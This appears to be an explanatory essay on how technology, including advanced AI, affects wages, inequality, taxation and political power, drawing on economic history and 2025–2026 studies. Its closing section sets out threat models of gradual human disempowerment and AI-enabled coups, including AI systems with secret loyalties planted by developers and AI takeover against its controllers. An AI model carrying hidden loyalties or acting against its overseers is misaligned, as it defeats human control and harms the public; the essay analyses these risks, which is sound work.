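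Near misses are useful evidence here because people survive to study them. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Bostrom writes that since the Cold War, researchers using declassified archives and officials' testimony have found a series of incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war. The two superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads, and scholars disagree about how close the superpowers came to using these weapons.

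Scientists also made mistakes about the physics. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which correctly showed that it wouldn't. But scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute. As Bostrom says, it was lucky that they made their error in the second calculation and not the first.

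This is only partial evidence. In a near miss, something also worked, such as a safeguard or an officer's good judgment, and a nuclear war might not have caused extinction. But if the chance of nuclear war was, say, 1% a year, there was still a 63% chance of avoiding one for the 46 years from 1945 to 1991, so we can't tell from the absence of war alone whether the system was safe or fairly lucky.

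Optimists reply that people get better at safety as they become richer and learn more. Flying is many times safer than it was fifty years ago, and doctors have eradicated smallpox. Nuclear weapons also became somewhat less dangerous. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack (the United States largely because of its submarines), so each had less reason to strike first. Treaties helped limit the number of nuclear states to nine. Scientists can also sometimes check for a catastrophe before risking it, as they did with Teller's worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

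This reply is a good reason not to treat every draw from the urn as equally dangerous. Its weakness is that much of the improvement came from trial and error. Investigators can make planes safer by studying crashes because a crash leaves people alive to study it. Greater knowledge can also make destruction easier, as with tools for making DNA. For the optimists to be right about advanced AI, safety research would have to keep pace with AI's abilities and find the worst problems before they happen. Past progress gives some reason to hope for this, but doesn't show that it will happen.

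### How far the record goes

The record justifies a presumption in favour of an ordinary technology, such as a better battery or a new crop. People have usually kept the benefits of such technologies and fixed the problems, so critics should have to point to a specific harm. But the presumption applies over generations. It gives people alive during the change little reason to expect to benefit, since they may die before the gains reach them. It is also much weaker for a technology that could replace most human work or cause a disaster nobody could correct.

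Another difficulty with using this record to argue for advanced AI is that the record also supports optimism about a future without it. If the past two centuries show that ordinary technology reliably makes life better, it should continue to do so in that future.

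## When new technology did not benefit most workers

Average income can rise over two centuries while several generations of workers gain almost nothing. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) accept that living standards have improved enormously since the Industrial Revolution, but note that, by many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. They think higher productivity raises wages only when a technology leaves enough for people to do and workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. They reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the assumption economists have often made that when workers produce more, employers will want more of them and bid up wages.

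### Mills and looms

Acemoglu and Johnson's 2023 book *Power and Progress* describes how farmers in medieval England acquired better ploughs, more horses and much better mills, but the peasants, about 90% of the population, gained almost nothing. Lords and the Church took most of the surplus and spent much of it on cathedrals and monasteries. Controlling the mills helped them do this, because a lord could make tenants grind their grain at his mill and pay for it. When a dean called Herbert built his own windmill at Bury St Edmunds in 1191, the abbot sent men to demolish it.

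Power may not be the whole explanation. England's population at least doubled between 1086 and 1300, so the extra food had to feed more people, and more people were looking for work. Then the Black Death killed between a third and a half of the English. Real wages (wages adjusted for prices) roughly doubled over the following century, even though Parliament passed laws to hold them down. Labourers hadn't won the vote or formed unions, but there were far fewer of them.

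The cotton industry is a better test because machines arrived quickly and in a known order. In the early 1700s it took over 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 it took 300. The machines put some spinners out of work, but people still wove by hand, so the cheap yarn created more work for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home. Thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners, and the years from about 1780 to 1800 were a golden age for handloom weavers.

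Then factory owners mechanised weaving too. Acemoglu and Johnson report that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Within a few decades, a smaller number of factory workers had replaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers. The factory workers earned less than the weavers once had and worked in dangerous conditions.

Power looms probably didn't cause all of this early fall. By the usual estimates, Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, compared with around 240,000 handloom weavers. Overcrowding must also have contributed, since anyone could learn the trade. But mechanisation caused some of that overcrowding too, because workers displaced by spinning machines were among those who took up weaving.

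In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor", but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* withdrawing that view. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' protests persuaded him. Their evidence is circumstantial but reasonable. Ricardo had heard the theoretical argument against his original view in 1817 and rejected it, so events are more likely than theory to have changed his mind.

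### Why more output needn't mean higher pay

The bandwagon argument rests on a confusion between average productivity, which is output per worker, and marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker would add. Employers' demand for workers depends on marginal productivity, and no law of economics makes the two rise together. Suppose ten workers make 100 shirts a day and an eleventh would add eight. The owner then buys machines that do most of the sewing. The ten workers now make 200 shirts a day, but an eleventh would add only five. Output per worker has doubled, while the most the owner would pay for another worker has fallen from the price of eight shirts to the price of five.

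For a whole economy, the same point follows from a simple identity:

average pay = labour share × output per worker

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the rest goes to owners of capital and land. New technology affects pay by changing both national income and the labour share.

Automation first displaces people from tasks, which lowers the labour share. It also makes output cheaper. Customers may then buy so much more that the industry hires people for the tasks it hasn't automated, which is how mechanical spinning helped weavers. Or they may spend their savings on other things and create jobs in other industries. New technology can also create tasks that didn't exist before, such as driving trains or repairing engines. Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks help workers most, because they raise the labour share as well as output. In Britain such tasks weren't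 widespread until after about 1850.

If automation cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 50%, average pay rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20%. If new tasks then bring the share back up to 55%, the growth needed falls to about 9%. So a machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces can be worse for workers than a much more productive one, because it takes over the task without adding much output. Self-service checkouts may be an example.

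Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers need bargaining power, since otherwise employers can keep most of the gain. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Some technologies also shift power towards employers by making workers easier to monitor. But wages rose after the Black Death, which suggests that a shortage of workers can sometimes raise pay without a union, so bargaining power probably matters most when workers are plentiful.

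### Britain's sixty-year pause

For decades, wages lagged behind output across the British workforce, not only among weavers. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%, or less than 0.2% a year. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. By 1900, when everyone who had been working in 1780 was dead, wages had nearly caught up, with a total rise of about 150% since 1780, against 177% for output per worker.

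The pause was deepest in the early nineteenth century, as Allen's annual growth rates show:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen argues that the new technology needed a lot of capital, such as factories and machines, and Britain didn't yet have enough, so capital became more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%, and profits grew from 20% of national income to more than 40%. The labour share fell from about 60% to around half. In Allen's account, this inequality eventually led to higher wages, because the owners saved and invested much of their profit. By the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise with output.

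If Allen is right, a similar pause could happen with AI, and heavy investment in data centres would help to end it. But investment raised wages in Victorian Britain because new factories still needed workers. If the new capital can do the workers' jobs, adding more of it may not help them.

Other economists have disputed Allen's figures. Gregory Clark argued that wages grew faster and output more slowly, which would make workers the winners, though Allen found neither of Clark's data series convincing. A more important challenge came from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who used newer data in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022) and found a much smaller gap between wage and output growth.

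In Crafts's figures, wages grew more slowly than output per worker when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought. When adjusted for the prices of what workers produced, wages roughly kept pace, and the labour share changed little. The two measures can differ in this way if food and rent become more expensive relative to factory goods. Crafts concluded that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity itself was growing slowly.

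Crafts's finding is the most encouraging evidence for supporters of AI. If Crafts is right, people who fear that AI will cut the labour share can't use the Industrial Revolution as their precedent. Rapid productivity growth from AI might even raise wages quickly. But this is limited reassurance, because the effects of a mild technology that left the labour share unchanged are weak evidence about the effects of a more powerful one. Prices are also a worry, because AI could make software and legal advice almost free while rents keep rising, and a worker who spends most of their pay on rent would hardly notice the gain.

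In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson attribute the pause in wage growth to a rising population. They estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 and found that swings in population strongly affected wages throughout. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, so pay falls unless technology makes up the difference. On this view, new machines held wages up while the population of England and Wales roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851.

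Most rich countries now have low birth rates and depend very little on farmland, so this cause of stagnant wages seems unlikely to return in its old form. But if an AI system can do a person's job, companies can copy it far faster than the Victorian population grew, and the effect on that person's wage might be similar.

These explanations are compatible, since a growing population and a shortage of capital would both have held wages down. Whichever matters most, workers waited decades for a substantial rise. The disagreement is over whether machines caused the delay, and so whether better machines would make another more likely.

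### Jobs and pay since the arrival of AI

The AI models in use so far can't do most people's whole jobs, so current evidence covers only the early stages of AI's effects on work. Most of it comes from the United States, and it suggests trouble for young office workers but no general loss of jobs.

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. It found that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations more exposed to AI fell 16% relative to employment in less exposed ones. In the August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June 2026, the gap is 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no evidence of job losses across the whole economy.

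The 19% figure means that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. It doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of their jobs. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay has barely adjusted, so those who do get jobs seem to earn about what they would have earned anyway.

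Some of the pattern suggests that AI is the cause. Employment has fallen mostly where people use AI to replace human tasks, and is flat or rising where they use it to help workers. The gap also remains when the three economists leave out technology firms or allow for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the trends had also begun to diverge before generative AI arrived. The economists call their results descriptive rather than causal. I think one payroll dataset is too little evidence to call an effect on young workers likely, but it is reasonable to suspect one.

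Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same problem among new graduates in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* and didn't find it. In June, July and August 2026, the months when graduates usually start looking for work, unemployment among new graduates hadn't risen significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching.

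This may be less of a contradiction than it seems. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupations, but isn't unemployed either. A survey can also miss a modest effect, so the lack of a significant rise doesn't prove there was no effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe the effects on the labour market so far as "small and somewhat mixed", with some impact on people early in their careers. They add that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and that most of the transition is probably still to come.

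In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers think the shortfall is mostly due to employers not hiring people, rather than laying them off.

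The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment, about 31.9 million, and the level it would have reached if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The gap includes the effects of anything that moved employment off that trend, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring spree during the pandemic. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause at first, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few employers could have reorganised their offices around it. AI could still be a growing part of the problem now.

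Spending on AI has created some work. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He finds that building them has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. He estimates that data centres and the stock market boom together have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

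Furman estimates a causal effect by comparing the economy with a simulated alternative, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the model, and he warns that it is "just one model". The estimate includes demand from building AI and from investors feeling richer, but not any effect of using AI at work. Furman thinks signs of higher productivity from that use are "debatable and not large". The demand could also disappear. If the data centre boom ended and AI share prices lost their gains, the model suggests growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year.

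So far, the gains to shareholders are much easier to see than any gains to workers. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, which may never arrive, so this doesn't show that AI has taken money from workers.

Furman also worries about how young people will learn their trades. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. This is one former manager's judgement, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. But if employers stop paying juniors to do routine analysis, it isn't clear where they will find experienced analysts in fifteen years. Experienced workers could benefit from AI for a while even as young people lose the jobs that would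 have given them the same experience.

### Who should decide what AI is for?

Acemoglu and Johnson think people can influence whether a technology replaces workers or gives them new tasks. In October 2026 Acemoglu posted questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them and collected the posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026).

Acemoglu asks whose objectives AI models pursue. The leaders of AI companies have become vastly richer and more influential, and he points out that their interests differ from those of American workers and of people in poor countries. He argues that democratic institutions should direct a technology that is expected to change everyone's life. He isn't convinced that competition between companies, or their leaders' good intentions, will steer it in a direction that benefits society.

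Gans agrees with a good deal of this. In an earlier review, *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he praised their book for taking power seriously, which few economists do. He also accepts that people in AI companies build their own preferences into their models and so impose them on everyone else, sometimes without users noticing. But he objects to Acemoglu's proposal, made mainly for safety reasons, to confine AI to safe uses. Gans thinks this would stop people from discovering what AI is good for and leave experiments "in the hands of the few". He says start-ups would suffer most, but admits he is biased because he has one. He would rather let people use AI and deal with problems as they appear, as societies already do when people behave badly.

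Gans is right that restrictions can concentrate the gains, because if only a few approved companies may use the best models, they will collect most of the profit. But fixing problems afterwards only works if the people who lose have a way to get them fixed. The handloom weavers complained for years, and Parliament did little. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about conditions in weaving, gathered in Manchester to support political reform. The authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

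Acemoglu's proposals on jobs are less restrictive than his safety proposals. According to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), he wants governments to encourage companies to buy "pro-worker" tools, which complement people's skills, and to fund demonstrations that such tools work. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, would go further and spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education and public services. Neither plan would stop anyone from experimenting, so Gans's objection to confining AI is a weak argument against them.

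Knowing which tools are pro-worker is harder. An official in 1790 would have had good reason to count the spinning machine as one, since it was making weavers prosperous, but twenty years later the weavers were in trouble. Officials today could at least track where employment rises and falls as companies adopt AI, but the technology keeps changing. A later version of a model that helps an accountant this year may be able to do the accountant's whole job.

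## Wages and wealth if machines can do all work

Economists generally think that investment raises wages because new machines need workers, as they did in Victorian Britain. A carpenter has only two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two did. As hammers become plentiful, their owners earn less from each one, and employers pay more for carpenters. So when rich people save and invest, they lower the return on capital and raise other people's wages.

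In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would end this. They compare capital to water in a desert. If a few people own all the wells, they can charge a lot. But if they keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls by more than the supply grows, and they end up poorer as a group. By contrast, robots that could do every job, including building more robots, would stay useful however many there were.

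The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers, but is probably right about an automated future.

### Ten times the capital

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily capital can replace labour. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States.

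A production function with a constant elasticity makes it possible to work out what happens to wages:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Choose units so that each worker starts with one unit of capital and makes one unit of output. Then *a* is capital's starting share of income, here one third. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker would add to output:

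*w* = (1 − *a*)(*Y*/*L*)^(1/σ)

Now give every worker ten times as much capital and change nothing else.

| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 times | 1.7 times | 5.4 times |
| Infinite | 83% | 4.0 times | unchanged | 10 times |

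With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners add so much capital that their total income falls. With an elasticity of 2, the wage rises by about 72% even though the labour share falls from 67% to 39%, because workers get a smaller share of a much larger output. In this model, more capital raises the wage whenever the elasticity is finite.

In the example, only the number of machines increases. Better AI would also let machines take over new tasks, which can cut wages, as it did for the handloom weavers.

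### When a machine sets the wage

An infinite elasticity of substitution means that machines and workers are perfect substitutes. Nobody would then pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

Suppose a robot costs $50,000, loses 30% of its value each year and must also earn its owner a 3% annual return. That is $16,500 a year, and power and repairs add $3,500. If the robot works 8,000 hours a year, it costs $2.50 an hour. A person who works just as fast for 2,000 hours a year could earn at most $5,000, which is far below the cost of living in any rich country today.

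The cost of living would probably fall too, since robots would also grow food and build houses. If everything people needed became cheap enough, $5,000 might buy a comfortable life. The danger is that robots can't easily make more of some things, especially land. Demand from robot factories and solar farms could raise the price of land while cheaper robots pushed wages down, until a full-time wage didn't cover the rent. People could ignore the robots and go on working for one another, but only if they kept enough land and equipment to do it.

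This outcome isn't certain even if machines can make a version of everything. In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that wages might still be very high after what they call full automation, because people might pay a lot for human nurses or musicians, for example. They predict that labour's *share* of income will shrink towards nothing, but workers could still live well.

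Writing on Substack, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects AI's effects to appear in wages before employment. But in American payroll data on young workers, employment has changed first.

### Who would own the machines?

If most income came from capital, the distribution of income would depend on who owned the capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

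Even 0.75 probably understates how unequal incomes would become. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and robots would make companies more productive but not ordinary houses. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 after full automation. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

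If machines can do all work, wealth inequality could keep rising, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that ordinary savers can't. The share of American corporate capital held by private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. If one family's fortune grows at 8% a year and another's at 5%, the first will have grown about 17 times as much after a century. The poorer family could no longer catch up through wages. AI could narrow this difference in returns by helping small savers pool their money, though Trammell and Patel doubt that the difference would disappear.

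Matt Bruenig, who writes about the welfare state, doubts that a few AI companies will capture most of the national income. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), he notes that a single platform offers about 650 models, many of them free to download. This is a good argument against an AI monopoly, but people who own other things could still take the income. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect the scarce input to be the physical capital that AI needs, such as computers and robots. As AI improved, the owners of this capital would collect a share of income that rose towards 100%, even if the software were cheap.

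Poor countries have the most to lose. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of workers who could produce much more with imported machines and methods. Full automation would remove this advantage. Countries' relative incomes would then roughly match their relative starting capital per person. Oil or minerals would help some poor countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

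### Does the labour share have to vanish?

The economist Brian Albrecht replied to the essay in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share, but thinks a labour share near zero requires one of two much stronger assumptions. The first is that machines can perfectly replace people everywhere, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage. The second is that capital grows without limit, which requires the return on new capital to always stay above the return savers demand.

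That condition may be hard to meet. Savers want a return of perhaps 3% a year for waiting, and AI hardware might lose 30% of its value annually as better versions appear. People would then keep adding capital only if each extra dollar of it produced at least 33 cents a year, however much capital already existed. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on capital never falls below a third of its starting level. But if it started at 60%, this floor would be 20%, which is less than the 33% needed, so people would stop adding capital long before labour's share reached zero.

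Albrecht is right that easy substitution is not enough to reach zero. His 33% figure is less decisive, because hardware becomes obsolete that fast when the same money buys much better hardware a year later. Investors lose money on their old chips, but the economy's total computing power keeps growing. Trammell and Patel also expect better technology to make capital reproduce itself faster, which would raise the return on capital.

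Inequality could also be very high even if capital received most income rather than all of it. Suppose capital's share stopped at 80%, with capital as unequally owned as American wealth is now and wages as unequal as American incomes are. If the same people were at the top of both distributions, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.68, which is still above South Africa's record.

### Taxing capital, or taxing spending

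Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital heavily and progressively, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. Albrecht objects that this would hurt workers as long as wages still matter. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, they will invest less until the pre-tax return has risen enough to restore it, and wages will fall because there is less capital per worker.

In the economy with an elasticity of 2 and ten times the capital, a 10% tax on capital income eventually shrinks the capital stock by about 40% and lowers wages by about 14% if savers accept no reduction in their after-tax return. The government collects only 78 cents for every dollar that workers lose, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of the revenue.

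This calculation assumes that savers will not accept lower returns. Real savers may accept somewhat lower returns, and would then bear part of the tax. The objection also no longer applies once wages are negligible, because the tax can barely reduce them further. A capital tax would then slow growth, as Trammell and Patel concede, but it would still transfer income to people who own nothing.

Taxing consumption would avoid much of the problem. Suppose a person with $100 can earn 10% by saving it for a year. A consumption tax that takes a third of their spending leaves them $67 worth of goods now or $73 worth next year, so saving still earns 10%. A 50% tax on their interest would cut that return to 5%. A consumption tax also reaches existing fortunes, because their owners pay it when they spend the money.

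For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes as labour becomes less important. Taxes on wages would no longer raise enough revenue. With an ordinary assumption about how people respond to taxes (a labour supply elasticity of 0.5), their formula puts the maximum at 50% of output when capital's share is one third, but under 10% when it is nine tenths. They think taxes on ordinary returns to capital should play a supporting role when evasion or administrative costs limit the consumption tax. Profits beyond what investors needed to make an investment worthwhile are a better target because taxing them doesn't discourage investment, but governments struggle to identify these profits.

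Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing capital instead of consumption if AI systems, or owners with more money than they can enjoy, reinvest nearly everything, because a tax on human consumption would miss most of what the machines produced. In their simplest model, the government should take about 4% of the AI capital each year, roughly the rate at which people discount the future. Capital that would otherwise grow by 20% a year would still grow by about 15%. Under a different assumption about how people value consumption over time, the best tax rate rises to about 11%.

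In their January note, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue handed back in equal payments, wouldn't discourage saving. They still prefer taxing capital, partly because a flat consumption tax would let ownership, and the political influence it brings, become completely concentrated.

But investors can move capital to countries with lower taxes. If they earn 5% a year and put all their earnings into a lower-tax country, after about a decade it will hold twice as much of their capital as the higher-tax one. If they earn 100%, this takes a year. Robot factories could also move to places with few workers, so a country that taxed them heavily might lose them quickly. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax needs international agreement, which would be hard to get because the countries that refused could grow very rich. Even a worldwide agreement wouldn't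 answer Albrecht's objection, because people could still avoid the tax by saving less.

Taxing automation itself has a different purpose, which is to discourage companies from automating too much. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a company that replaces its workers saves their wages, but the workers then spend less, which reduces other companies' sales. As a result, companies automate more than would maximize their combined profits. In the model, a tax on automation fully corrects this, giving workers shares partly corrects it, and a basic income or a capital income tax doesn't correct it at all. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing robots used in production at this stage because it would discourage useful investment, but they deliberately leave out taxes meant to change how companies behave. Even if the model is right, officials would have to define automation, which is difficult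 when the same AI system helps one accountant and replaces another.

### Giving everyone a share

Governments also have to decide how to hand out the money. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange the main proposals by how much control over capital they give people:

- With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash and people own no capital unless they buy some.
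- A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on the public's behalf. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway uses its fund to support public services.
- With universal basic capital, people own shares themselves and live partly on the dividends.

Shares have an advantage over a tax on local businesses because shareholders keep receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. But some people would sell their shares and spend the money, so the government might have to restrict sales. A wealth fund avoids that problem and can buy into private companies that small savers can't invest in, but it would let politicians manage an enormous amount of capital.

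Public ownership is also a kind of insurance if governments start early. A fund that buys shares now pays today's prices. If AI makes capital far more valuable, the public gets part of the gain, and if it doesn't, most people will still have their wages. Korinek and Lockwood recommend wealth funds and universal basic capital as preparation for this reason. Governments can only buy as much protection as they can afford, and it would cost much more if they waited until AI had replaced most workers.

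AI companies have begun to join this debate. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks governments may need to tax "relevant companies" or raise capital gains taxes if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), from the DeepMind Institute run by Google's AI company, evaluates eleven policies on their feasibility, how well they would hold up in different economic scenarios, and their effects on people's welfare and power to make decisions.

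A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated method to assess 24 policies and recommends building a strategy around a negative income tax. Under such a tax, the government pays people with low earnings. For example, someone with no earnings might get $20,000, then lose 50 cents of it for each dollar they went on to earn. This suits an uncertain transition well because it costs relatively little while most people have good jobs, and payments rise automatically if wages fall. But it still needs a source of revenue other than wages, so it has to be combined with the taxes on consumption and capital.

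### Would plenty make up for the inequality?

Suppose machines raised output per person to ten times today's level and all the income went to the owners of capital. If the government shared out 10% of that income equally, everyone would receive today's average income, including people who owned nothing and had no job. Sharing out 25% would give everyone two and a half times today's average. American governments already collect about 25% of GDP in taxes, though they spend much of that on things other than payments to individuals.

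If output per person grows to *g* times its present level, the government must share out 1/*g* of it to give everyone today's average income. So the most worrying case is one where machines replace workers but are only slightly more productive. If output grew by 50%, the government would have to share out two thirds of it, and taxes that high could reduce output.

Without full automation, ordinary growth of 2% a year would multiply average income by 2.7 over fifty years. The government would have to share out 27% of the automated society's output, which is ten times today's, to give everyone that much.

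Nearly everyone would be materially better off than today, even with extreme inequality, if the gains were large and governments redistributed even a modest part of them. People could still be worse off in other ways, since they also care about their standing, their purpose and their say in politics. Without redistribution, people who owned little could be much worse off than today, however high average income became.

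There is some reason to expect redistribution within rich countries. Bruenig argues that ordinary welfare-state tools would also work on inequality caused by AI, and Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour isn't considered very valuable, especially the elderly. But the elderly can vote, and most of them paid taxes while they worked. People in poor countries neither vote in the countries that could tax most of the machines nor have paid taxes there. Rich countries now give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid, and an American basic income would not help a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to a robot in Texas.

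## Political power when states and firms need fewer people

A rich government could easily afford to share the income from machines if it wanted to. Governments have had practical reasons to look after ordinary people, who do the work, pay the taxes, fight the wars and buy what companies sell. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken all these reasons. People might then lose most of their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if nobody tried to take it.

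### Losing influence without a coup

Institutions serve people partly because people have some explicit control over them, through voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it also matters that institutions can't function without people. Even a dictator needs workers who are healthy and soldiers who will follow orders, and so has a reason not to treat people badly.

AI would reduce the revenue a government risks losing when it refuses workers' demands. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, of which 80 comes from taxes on workers. If a tenth of the workers go on strike or leave the country, the government loses 8% of its revenue. Suppose instead that machines do nearly all the work and the government raises 200, of which only 5 comes from workers. Losing a tenth of the workers would then reduce its revenue by 0.25%. The second government could afford to be more generous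 than the first, but it would have much less to lose by refusing.

Some institutions might keep people involved anyway, but they would struggle against competitors that didn't. A company whose managers approve every contract will lose business to one whose AI agrees terms in seconds. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't. Each replacement can be sensible for whoever makes it, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone meaning harm.

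Losses in one area also worsen losses in the others. People without wages have less money to give to political campaigns. Politicians who get most of their revenue from AI companies will hesitate to regulate them. If AI produces most of the news and entertainment, it will influence what people want from politics. And if people revolt, the government may have automated police that never change sides.

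*AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the heads of several AI companies disagreed about how people might lose control. Sam Altman of OpenAI said people shouldn't willingly let AI decide humanity's direction. Alexandr Wang of Meta was more worried that people would be unable to steer AI systems that build their own successors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could work independently on bounded tasks such as designing cancer drugs, but that efficiency wouldn't make its decisions about governing society legitimate. This distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain, because a minister who always signs the AI's draft of a law has formal authority over the decision but doesn't use it.

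In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. Humans would own the machines and collect the income that workers lost. Presidents and chief executives would keep their formal powers and, if their AI systems were truthful, would learn that they were losing control while they could still act. Davidson guesses that a future in which developers solve alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

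Davidson is probably right that owners and officials would be the last to lose power. But owners need courts and police to protect their property, so their position depends on their relationship with whoever controls them. For the other eight billion people, it makes little difference whether a few humans still have power.

### Seizing power with AI

A small group could also take power on purpose. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that coup leaders have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace those people. They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves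 and use it to plan the coup, hack their opponents and design weapons.

Such a coup requires AI that reliably obeys the plotters, while in an AI takeover, the AI acts against the people who are supposed to control it.

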